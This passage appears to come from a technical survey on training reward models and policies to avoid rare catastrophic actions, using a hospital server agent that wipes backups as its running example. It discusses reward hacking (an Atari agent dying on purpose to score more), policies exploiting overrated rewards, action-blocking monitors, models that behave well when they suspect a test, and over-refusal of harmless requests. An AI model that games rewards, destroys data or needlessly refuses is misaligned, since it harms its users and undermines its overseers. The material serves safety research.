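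To check whether the reward model relies on surface cues, the developer can remove the destructive command from a dangerous plan and score the plan again. If the edited plan is harmless but still scores far below the safe one, the model is probably relying on something else in the text.

### When to correct for targeted collection

Adding 800 dangerous comparisons to the 200 in the running example raises their share of the training data from 0.2% to 1%. If their share in deployment is 0.2%, their importance weight is 0.2. Multiplying this by a relative cost of 100 gives each dangerous comparison a weight of 20, whereas each of the original 200 would have had a weight of 100. Their total influence is the same, but the effective sample size rises from 6,800 to 28,700, and a wrong label on a dangerous comparison has a fifth of the influence.

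The correction is exact only if the developer knows how likely each comparison was to enter the dataset. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) introduced an algorithm that chooses which examples people label and uses importance weights to correct the resulting bias. The algorithm selects examples at random with known probabilities, so the right weight for each example is the inverse of its probability of selection, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains. For example, if specialists label every comparison that a screening model flags and one in 50 of the rest, the flagged comparisons get a weight of 1 and the others get a weight of 50.

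Nobody knows the probability that a contractor will think of a particular attack, so this method doesn't work for handwritten failures. The developer can at best estimate how common each broad kind of danger is in use, and apply the same importance weight to every failure of that kind. For a danger that has never occurred in use, even that estimate is mostly guesswork.

Correcting the training data is not always wise either. Without the cost factor, 1,000 comparisons at a weight of 0.2 would have no more influence than 200 ordinary ones, which defeats part of the purpose of collecting them. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) found that the bias from targeted selection can help large networks trained on little data, because it acts as regularisation. *Active Learning to Overcome Sample Selection Bias* (2011), a paper on classifying variable stars, found that importance weights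 barely changed the performance of a flexible model, and recommended labelling new stars instead.

In training, the correction is most useful when the reward model can't fit both ordinary and dangerous comparisons well. If it can, the developer can leave the new comparisons at a weight of 1 and see whether that is enough. The correction is also needed to estimate the average loss in use from a test set that has a larger share of dangerous cases than occurs in use.

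### Collect, weight or both

Before paying for new comparisons, the developer can test whether the model lacks information about danger or gives too little weight to the information it has. The developer sets aside 50 of the 200 dangerous comparisons for testing and runs three experiments:

- Train with 50, 100 and 150 dangerous comparisons at weights of 30, 15 and 10. Their total weight stays the same, so any improvement comes from the added information.
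- Train with all 150 at weights of 1, 10 and 100. Any improvement comes from the added influence.
- Leave out one kind of danger at a time and test the model on it. Poor results suggest that the model will also miss kinds of danger that nobody has collected.

With only 50 test comparisons, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the developer should repeat the experiments with different splits. The results of the first two then suggest what to do:

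| Accuracy rises with more comparisons | Accuracy rises with weight | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither if accuracy is high; otherwise check the labels and the model |
| No | Yes | Raise the weight |
| Yes | No | Collect more and keep the weight at 1 |
| Yes | Yes | Do both, lowering the weight as the number grows |

If the model fails on the kinds of danger left out of training, the developer should collect more comparisons whatever the table suggests.

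For the hospital agent, the best default seems to be collecting more dangerous comparisons and also weighting them more heavily. The existing 200 are unlikely to cover the many ways an agent could damage a server. The developer could aim for 800 new ones spread over different destructive actions, with harmless twins and labels from specialists, and test weights of up to about 20. Raising the weight on the existing 200 only takes another training run, so it can start while people are still writing the new comparisons.

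## Giving danger its own model

However a developer weights the comparisons, a reward model gives each behaviour a single score, so enough helpfulness can make up for any danger. Suppose a reward model has learned to subtract 5 points for wiping the hospital's backups, which is usually enough to outweigh any benefit. If the disk is nearly full and the server is about to crash, wiping the backups is the quickest way to keep it running, and the model may add 6 points for that, leaving the wipe one point ahead. A larger loss weight might raise the penalty to 7 or 9 points, but a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh it.

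The main alternative is to train a second model that scores only danger. The developer can combine the two scores using a threshold, which overrides helpfulness whenever the danger score is too high. They can also subtract a multiple of the danger score as a penalty, or train the model to maximise helpfulness while keeping danger below a limit. A penalty still produces a weighted sum, so, as with a single score, enough helpfulness can outweigh danger unless the penalty exceeds the whole range of the helpfulness score.

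### Llama 2's safety model

Meta used a threshold in 2023. *Llama 2* describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The safety model was trained on 90% safety comparisons and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness data was especially useful for ranking pairs of safe responses.

The table gives both models' accuracy on Meta's test sets, by how strongly annotators preferred the better response.

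| Strength of preference | Safety pairs, safety model | Safety pairs, helpfulness model | Helpfulness pairs, safety model | Helpfulness pairs, helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3 | 89.9 | 64.6 | 80.7 |
| Better | 76.3 | 73.2 | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 65.7 | 63.8 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3 | 54.5 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| All pairs | 64.5 | 62.8 | 56.2 | 63.2 |

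The safety model misranked 5.7% of the clearest safety pairs and the helpfulness model 10.1%, so specialising removed nearly half of the errors. On the clearest helpfulness pairs, the safety model was 16 percentage points less accurate than the helpfulness model, which is why Meta needed both. The table doesn't show that two models are better than one well-weighted model, because neither model was trained to do both jobs.

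Meta combined the scores, which run from 0 to 1, with a switch:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15,\\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On the safety test set, 89% of the responses scoring below 0.15 were unsafe (the precision), but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses (the recall). The missed 45% matter less on tagged prompts, where the safety score is the whole reward. On an untagged prompt, a missed response receives its helpfulness score as the reward. In one of Meta's examples, an explanation of how the masterminds of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. If the prompt were untagged, the reward would be 0.98, but a safety score of 0.14 would have reduced it to 0.14.

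The switch also doesn't guarantee that unsafe responses get lower rewards than safe ones. An unsafe response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a higher reward than a safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.10. A developer who copies the rule should give every overridden response a fixed reward lower than any reward a safe response can get.

Training on comparisons alone doesn't make scores comparable across prompts, so Meta added a term to the safety model's loss that teaches it to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. With a threshold of 0.5, this raised recall of unsafe responses from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy at ranking pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. The 90.4% isn't comparable with the 55% above, because a threshold of 0.5 flags many more responses, including more safe ones.

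### A cost model with a meaningful zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a similar second model, which they call a cost model because higher scores mean more harm. As in PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators labelled each response as safe or unsafe and judged which response in each pair was more harmful. If $C_+$ is the cost of the more harmful response and $C_-$ the cost of the other, the loss is

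$$L = -\log\sigma(C_+ - C_-) - \log\sigma(s_+C_+) - \log\sigma(s_-C_-),$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so a score of zero marks the boundary on every prompt. With these labels, a pair of two dangerous behaviours teaches the model that both are dangerous, as well as which is worse.

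Over three rounds of training, the cost models correctly classified 85% to 96% of test responses as safe or unsafe and correctly ranked 74% to 76% of pairs.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero. They considered that too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0,$$

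where $R$ is the helpfulness score and $d$ makes the limit stricter or looser. In practice the policy maximises $R - \lambda C$, and training adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes. If the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and harm counts for more. If the average is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls.

Three rounds of training, starting from the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca, lowered the share of harmful responses on the team's evaluation prompts from 53.1% to 2.5%. The constraint was only part of the reason, since researchers also attacked the model before the second and third rounds and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. A separate test compared the adaptive $\lambda$ with seven fixed values from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal but worsened the other, and values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adaptive version, with GPT-4 as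 the judge.

### What an average limit allows

A limit on average cost lets many safe responses offset a catastrophic one. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation". Suppose listing files has a cost of −1 and wiping the backups has a cost of 10, with $d$ at zero. The agent can wipe the backups in one task out of 11 and still meet the limit. To allow only one wipe per million tasks, the developer would have to set $d$ to 0.999989.

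The constraint also doesn't remove the trade-off between helpfulness and danger. Once $\lambda$ has settled, the policy is maximising a weighted sum, $R-\lambda C$. The constraint sets the weight automatically, but on any single task, enough helpfulness can still outweigh the danger.

One remedy is to count every negative cost as zero before averaging, so that safe responses can't offset dangerous ones. A limit of 0.00001 on the average would then allow one wipe per million tasks. But such a small average would be very hard to measure during training. If the agent wipes the backups once in 10,000 tasks, which is 100 times too often, 95% of batches of 512 responses contain no wipe at all. Those batches have a measured cost of zero, so $\lambda$ falls when it should rise.

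Later methods try to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF has no formal guarantee of meeting even the average limit, and proposes a version with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates a response.

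### Dropping the comparisons

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that a cost model shouldn't learn from comparisons at all. They imagine two safe responses, one slightly less safe than the other. The comparison pushes up the cost of the less safe response, while its "safe" label pushes that cost down. $K$ responses have $K$ labels but $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so five responses give two comparisons per label. At that ratio, if the safer response has a cost of −0.9, the other's cost settles at about 0.1, which is above zero and so classes a safe response as unsafe.

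This example is weaker than it looks. It holds the safer response's cost fixed at −0.9. If training can lower that cost too, both costs can fall well below zero in the right order, which satisfies the comparison and both labels. Dai and colleagues' loss also includes both labels every time a pair appears, so the comparisons can't outnumber the labels. With one comparison per label, the other response's cost settles at −0.45 even if the safer response's cost stays fixed. The problem could still occur in a network that can't change the two costs independently.

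The second objection, that the cost model reacts to alarming words, is better supported. The model classified the reply "No—social engineering is dangerous and unethical; do not attempt it" as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues trained a replacement on 2,500 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe, including harmless ones with alarming words. They applied both cost models to a Safe RLHF policy's responses to 1,000 prompts, and people checked the responses each model classified as safe.

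| Cost model | Passed as safe | Really safe | Really unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Pandit and colleagues | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The older model rejected at least 628 safe responses, which is hard to reconcile with the accuracy that Dai and colleagues reported, though the prompts were different. The new model is clearly better for usefulness, but it isn't obviously better at preventing catastrophes. About 9% of the responses that each model passed were unsafe, and the new model passed nine times as many unsafe responses as the older one.

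Their other change replaces the adaptive $\lambda$ with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d,\,0\big).$$

They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$ if $\lambda$ is at least $R_{\max}/\epsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument requires a $\lambda$ twice as large. The limit still applies to the average, as they acknowledge, so safe responses can offset dangerous ones. With a large $\lambda$ of 30, every test response fell in the safe region, but many became much less helpful.

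People compared responses from the new policy and the Safe RLHF policy on 1,172 prompts, and found the new policy's response less harmful 677 times and more harmful 455 times. Pandit and colleagues changed the cost model and the penalty together, so the result doesn't show which change helped. Dai and colleagues had tried using a safety classifier's output as the cost and found it much worse at reducing harm than their combined loss. The two papers' results therefore conflict on whether comparisons help, and label quality may matter more than the form of the loss.

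Pandit and colleagues also apply the penalty to each response separately. The policy generates several candidates, and the system picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda\max(C-d,0)$. If $\lambda$ is large enough and at least one candidate is safe, the chosen response exceeds the limit by at most $\epsilon$. This method is closer to what a developer worried about catastrophes needs, but it depends on the cost model detecting the danger.

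### Costs with a long tail

A cost model can rank every behaviour correctly and still underestimate the average cost. If three plans cost 1, 2 and 100, fitted costs of 1, 2 and 3 keep them in the same order but give an average of 2 instead of about 34. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue that safety costs often have a long tail because one accident leads to others. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is more likely to hit another. They find that Bradley-Terry cost models tend to produce symmetric distributions, which leave out the tail.

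They tested this on simulated robots, where they knew the true costs. One agent used their method, another used a cost model trained the same way as Dai and colleagues', and a third had access to the true costs. The table shows each agent's average true cost after training.

| Task | Limit | Standard cost model | Li and colleagues' method | True costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 4.82 |
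| Walker2d | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 5.03 |
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 36.17 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 38.25 |

With the standard cost model, the agent exceeded the limit in five of the six tasks. The excess was small compared with the variation between runs on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, but it was 20% to 35% on three navigation tasks.

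Their main fix is a "dead zone", which replaces the loss on an unsafe label, $-\log\sigma(C)$, with $-\log\sigma(C-\delta)$. This applies a margin to the label instead of the comparison and pushes $C$ further above zero for unsafe behaviours. A $\delta$ of 1 worked best, while 0.1 made little difference and 2 made the agent too cautious.

With the dead zone but a cost model trained only on data collected in advance, the agent still exceeded the limit, with costs of 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push. The full method also collects fresh labels during policy training and adjusts $\delta$ until the predicted share of unsafe behaviours matches the observed share. This works when violations are common. If the agent wipes the backups once in 10,000 tasks, a small batch of fresh labels will almost always contain no violations, and matching a share of zero could lower $\delta$.

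Li and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a one-billion-parameter language model. Their method had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. They assume the labels contain no mistakes, a serious limitation for dangers that people often miss.

### Blocking dangerous actions

A danger model can also stop an action before it happens. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tried this with agents learning three Atari games. A person watched each agent for about four and a half hours, blocked any action about to cause a catastrophe and substituted a safe one. The team then trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the rest of training. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

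Missing a catastrophe is much worse than blocking a safe action, so the team set the classifier's threshold low enough to miss almost no catastrophes. They suggest starting with a very low threshold, which blocks many safe actions, and raising it gradually until the agent can learn the game. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the classifier |
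|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent dies on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Road Runner was harder because its catastrophes were more varied and the agent gained from causing them. It could repeat level 1, where it scored more points than on level 2, by dying at the right moment. An early classifier worked well for the first 16 million frames of the agent's training, but then the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The classifier didn't recognise the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the classifier's 20,000 training frames and retrained it, which cut the average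 death rate by a factor of 20.

The team also tried the penalty without the blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than any reward the agent could earn in a game, so a catastrophe was never worth causing, but the agents kept causing them throughout training. In Pong, this happened because an agent that had learned to avoid catastrophes no longer experienced them, so further training could erase what it had learned. The probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. The networks were small by current standards, but the experiment shows that a penalty large enough in theory can still fail during training.

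Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that an agent could avoid at the last moment. Wiping the backups is a danger of that kind, since blocking one command prevents it. Blocking would work less well if the agent damaged the backups by changing several settings, each of which looked harmless.

### When a second model helps

A second model works best when danger is easy to recognise, as does the separate penalty suggested for calibrated reward models. The developer can then train it on data without comparisons, such as incident reports or the outcomes of simulated plans, and use it to block actions after training. Separate labels may also be more reliable. Dai and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they weighed both in one preference.

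If the developer has only the same 200 dangerous comparisons, adding a second model mostly moves the rarity problem to that model. The second model doesn't have to share its capacity with ordinary preferences, but it has no more examples of danger to learn from, so it may need weights as well. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues weighted their examples so that catastrophic and safe actions had equal influence. Danger is now a rare label, as in the medical studies, so a developer who balances the data should apply King and Zeng's correction or choose the threshold on data with a realistic share of dangerous behaviours.

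Collecting enough examples can also take a long time. The Pong classifier needed only 120 catastrophes, which took about four hours to collect because one frame in 166 was catastrophic. After the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculated that collecting 120 at that rate would have taken 110 days.

When unsafe responses are rarer, a larger share of the responses a threshold flags are safe, as with the screening classifier described earlier. In Meta's safety data, about 44% of responses were unsafe. If its test set had the same mix, the 0.15 threshold flagged about 5% of the safe responses. If only one response in 1,000 were unsafe, about 99% of flags would be false alarms at the same detection and false-positive rates. Ordinary prompts would probably cause fewer false alarms, though.

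The harm from those false alarms depends on how the developer uses the model. In policy training, each one teaches the policy to avoid a useful behaviour. For the hospital agent, a flag could instead pause the command until a member of staff confirms it. A very low threshold is then practical, as long as the agent runs few commands that could destroy data. Weighting remains useful for dangers that are hard to judge from one plan alone, such as a choice between two migrations that each risk losing records.

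## Testing the reward model and the policy trained on it

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the final test needs dangerous comparisons that were not used to train the reward model, choose the weights or decide when to stop. Suppose the developer has 50 such comparisons and the model ranks them all correctly. A model with a true error rate of $p$ does this with probability $(1-p)^{50}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, the perfect result therefore rules out only error rates above 5.8%.

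The table gives the highest error rate that each result allows at 95% confidence.

| Dangerous test comparisons | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.47% | 0.63% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

If the reward model makes no errors on the test comparisons, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 divided by the number of comparisons. Getting that limit down to 1% takes about 300 comparisons, but the dataset in the running example has only 200. A good model can also fail this test by chance, since one with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of ranking all 300 correctly.

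These limits hold only if the developer uses the test set once. Suppose ten reward models fitted with different weights each have a true error rate of 5%. If their errors are independent, there is a 55% chance that at least one of them ranks all 50 test comparisons correctly, and the developer would probably pick that one.

Near-duplicates weaken the test too. If testers write ten variants of each of 30 situations, the model will tend to get all ten variants of a situation right or all ten wrong. If errors on variants of the same situation have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 comparisons provide about as much information as 55 independent ones.

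### Testing on new kinds of danger

If the developer splits one collection of dangerous comparisons at random, the test pairs come from the same writers as the training pairs and involve the same kinds of danger. A model that has only learned to penalise any plan mentioning backups could then pass the test. The test pairs should therefore come from different writers and involve different kinds of danger. For the hospital agent, they could involve locking doctors out of patient records or corrupting a database during a migration.

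Test results can be badly misleading when the test set omits a kind of input. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) told a language model never to reveal a secret password, then used its results on a small set of requests for the password to forecast how likely the worst request in a larger set was to succeed. When the small set contained only the mildest kind of request and the larger set only the other kinds, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.08 to 13.83. The experiment tested a language model's behaviour, but the same problem could easily affect tests of a reward model's rankings.

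The arithmetic for comparisons also applies to kinds of danger. If the developer withholds ten kinds from training and the model handles all ten, its failure rate across kinds could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This bound assumes the ten are a random sample, but they are the ones somebody thought of. After the test, the developer can add the withheld kinds to the training data, but the next test will then need new ones.

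### Which misrankings affect the policy

Besides accuracy and calibration, the developer should report the reward gap on each dangerous test pair, because a policy may need a gap of several points. Some misrankings also matter far more than others once a policy trains on the scores. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which ones matter for policy gradient methods, the usual way of training a policy on a reward model. In their simplest case, training changes the logit of a behaviour $y$ (its log-probability before rescaling) at the rate

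$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is how often the policy chooses the behaviour, $r(y)$ is its score and $V$ is the average score of everything the policy does. Training pushes down a behaviour that scores below the average, even if the reward model wrongly ranks it above a better one.

Some errors in the reward model help the policy learn. Suppose the best behaviour has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy starts out much more likely to choose the mediocre behaviour than the best one. It can then settle on the mediocre behaviour for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre behaviour −1 lets the policy reach the best one sooner.

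Shang and colleagues therefore propose harm-aware accuracy, which counts a comparison as correct if

$$r(\text{rejected}) < \max\big\{r(\text{preferred}),\, \bar V\big\},$$

where $\bar V$ is the average score of a sample of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Ordinary accuracy leaves out $\bar V$.

Harm-aware accuracy was tested by training four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policy's improvement better than ordinary accuracy did. But the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative, so choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy could easily lead to a worse policy. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on the prompts used for policy training.

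Harm-aware accuracy is too lenient for dangerous comparisons, because it treats an error as harmful only if it slows the growth of the average reward. For example, the hospital agent asks what to delete 60% of the time (score 1.0), deletes temporary files 39.8% of the time (0.8) and wipes the backups 0.2% of the time. If the reward model gives the wipe 0.9, ordinary accuracy counts ranking it above deleting temporary files as an error, but harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because 0.9 is below the average score of 0.92. With β at 0.1, the best policy under the standard objective still wipes the backups 0.11% of the time, about 1,100 times the target of one in a million.

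Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to comparisons between responses the policy rarely produces. This didn't consistently improve the predictions, and it would give a rare catastrophe even less weight.

A stricter rule suits dangerous comparisons better. If $V_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's average score, the best policy's probability of a behaviour is at most

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\; e^{(r(y)-V_{\text{ref}})/\beta}.$$

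The developer can count a dangerous comparison as correct only if the dangerous behaviour scores at least 9.2 times β below that average. The best policy is then at least 10,000 times less likely to produce that behaviour than the reference policy is.

### What optimisation finds

A reward model can pass all these tests and still produce a terrible policy, because policy training selects for behaviours that the reward model overrates, including ones absent from both the training and test comparisons.

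How bad this gets depends partly on how large the rarest errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution, one behaviour in a million has an error above 4.8 standard deviations. If they follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, that threshold is about 60 standard deviations. This t distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

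The usual safeguard is a penalty on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, which is the log of the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's, averaged over what the new policy does. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any limit on divergence above zero, some policy reaches the score within the limit by very occasionally choosing a behaviour with an enormous score.

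Suppose the reference policy's scores follow the t distribution above. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from about one in a billion to 1% increases its average score by about 15, at a divergence of 0.15. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000,000 to one in 100,000 gives the same increase at a divergence of 0.0003. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, that increase would require a divergence of at least 37.

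If these enormous scores are errors and the true value has a light tail, the high-scoring policy may be no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The outcome is better when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. In that case, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit.

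The theorem shows that bad policies with high scores and little drift exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. Both appeared mostly light-tailed, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for text that the larger model would overrate. Using the best result 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a divergence of 13. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and both models are now old.

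Light tails don't make a reward model safe either. The hospital agent's faulty reward model had no score above 1.5, yet the best policy wiped the backups 31% of the time with β at 0.1. The reward model's error fell on the worst behaviour, so it wasn't independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues say real reward models seem to violate independence too.

An upper limit on scores is an easy precaution that removes the heavy upper tail. The developer should not set a lower limit, since it could give a clumsy answer and a catastrophe the same score.

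Because none of this predicts what a particular policy will do, the developer has to train one and watch it:

1. Train policies at several values of β, including one smaller than planned, so that any overrated behaviour shows up more often.
2. Run each policy on simulated tasks, and record both the score and what happened to the backups.
3. Have specialists inspect the highest-scoring runs and every run that did damage.
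4. Add the overrated behaviours to the comparisons, retrain, and test the new policy on tasks it hasn't met.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Giving dangerous comparisons too much weight tends to lead to refusals of harmless requests. Tanwar and Atanasova's reward models are an extreme case. They were trained only on harmlessness comparisons, which is like giving those comparisons unlimited weight, and they nearly always scored the refusal higher. An overall average can hide such a change, as it did for Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighted model.

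Both results are for reward models, and policy training can make the problem worse. Suppose a policy initially refuses 2% of harmless requests, and the reward model scores refusing them half a point above helping. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy refuses 75% of them. A policy can also settle on refusing, which is mediocre behaviour, if it starts out much more likely to refuse than to find the best answer.

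Harmless plans that closely resemble dangerous ones make good test cases. The developer should count both refusals and needless requests for permission. Detecting a rise in their combined rate from 2% to 5% with 80% probability takes about 590 harmless test cases for each policy. If a weight of 100 causes more refusals than a weight of 10 without making the policy safer, the developer should use 10.

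### Failures too rare to sample

A policy that never wipes the backups in testing may still wipe them too often once deployed. Showing directly that the rate is below one per million tasks takes about three million simulated tasks without a wipe. Deliberate attacks find failures faster, but *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that such attacks don't show how likely those failures are under a given mix of inputs.

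In importance sampling, the developer samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then uses importance weights to estimate the real failure rate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a single request. The method alters the model's internal activations to create a less safe version, then samples from that version. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

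A developer could similarly run a reckless copy of the hospital agent in simulation to estimate how often the original fails. The estimate will be too low if the original fails in a way that the copy never tries. Long plans can also have extreme weights, which shrink the effective sample size just as large loss weights do.

Extrapolation does not require finding a failure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared extrapolation with importance sampling on transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model outputting a particular next token, which had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, but gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

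The better extrapolation method splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ artificial ones. It did better than a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution, but worse than both importance sampling methods. All the methods did at least slightly better than ordinary sampling.

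That ranking depends on how one scores an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dropped the adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tended to overestimate and did best when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily. That scoring is probably right for catastrophes, because an estimate of zero would falsely reassure the developer.

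When the scoring treated both kinds of error about equally, Parulekar and Liu's own method usually did best. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If 10% of cases reach the first level of severity, 10% of those reach the second, and so on, one in a million reaches the sixth. Eshra and colleagues used the same idea with as few as 200 evaluations, but they measured excessively long and repetitive output. Their probabilities also apply to an artificial mix of prompts. For the hospital agent, severity could be the probability the agent assigns to the destructive command.

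The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, wants to estimate such risks from a model's internal structure. Its *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active together. If each is independently active 1% of the time, the probability is $10^{-40}$, which is too small to measure by sampling. The case for this approach is strongest for a model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test, because searching for failures might never find one. In 2024, the centre said that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

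It has since succeeded in a much simpler setting. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the distribution of activations changes from layer to layer, without sampling. For some computing budgets, its estimates had less than a hundredth of the error of ordinary sampling, and the advantage grew as events became rarer. But the networks had random weights and normally distributed inputs, so a developer can't yet use the method on a trained agent.

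### Forecasting from near misses

Near misses can also help forecast rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum build on a 2025 method by Jones and colleagues, which scores each test task by how close the model came to failing. If $p$ is the probability of failure on a task, the score is $-\log(-\log p)$. The method takes the highest scores, usually the top ten, and fits a straight line to the log of the share of tasks that score above each one. Extending the line gives a forecast for much rarer tasks.

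Suppose the hospital agent has at least a one-in-a-million chance of wiping the backups on one task in 100, and at least a one-in-10,000 chance on one task in 1,000. On the straight line, $-\log p$ shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in rarity, so one task in a million would have at least a 6.5% chance of ending in a wipe.

The forecast is too low if the test lacks a rare and dangerous kind of task. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on real prompts marked as toxic. For every model, the forecast underestimated the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word.

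To make the forecast work, they train the model to reduce the forecast error, repeatedly splitting the training tasks into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training directly against leaks. It also lowered the highest leak probability by about as much as direct training did. In a maze with rare traps, it cut the error by a factor of 14, about the same as ordinary training for higher reward.

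A model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum left out a safeguard that blocks any update that would raise a risk score, the forecast improved, but the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The training tasks in the main experiments also included the same rare kinds as the final test. The method can therefore make known dangers easier to forecast, but the results don't show that it works for dangers missing from the training tasks.

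### Reducing rare failures during policy training

A policy can still have rare failures even if the comparisons used to fit its reward model were weighted well, because in ordinary training the policy learns only from what it produces. If the hospital agent almost never wipes the backups, the low score for doing so almost never affects training, however accurate that score is.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called RePULSe. The method trains a second language model to produce responses that the reward model scores badly but that the policy might still give. It trains the policy by combining the usual update towards higher scores with one that directly lowers the probability of those bad responses. The second model keeps learning as the policy changes, so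 it can still find bad responses after they have become rare.

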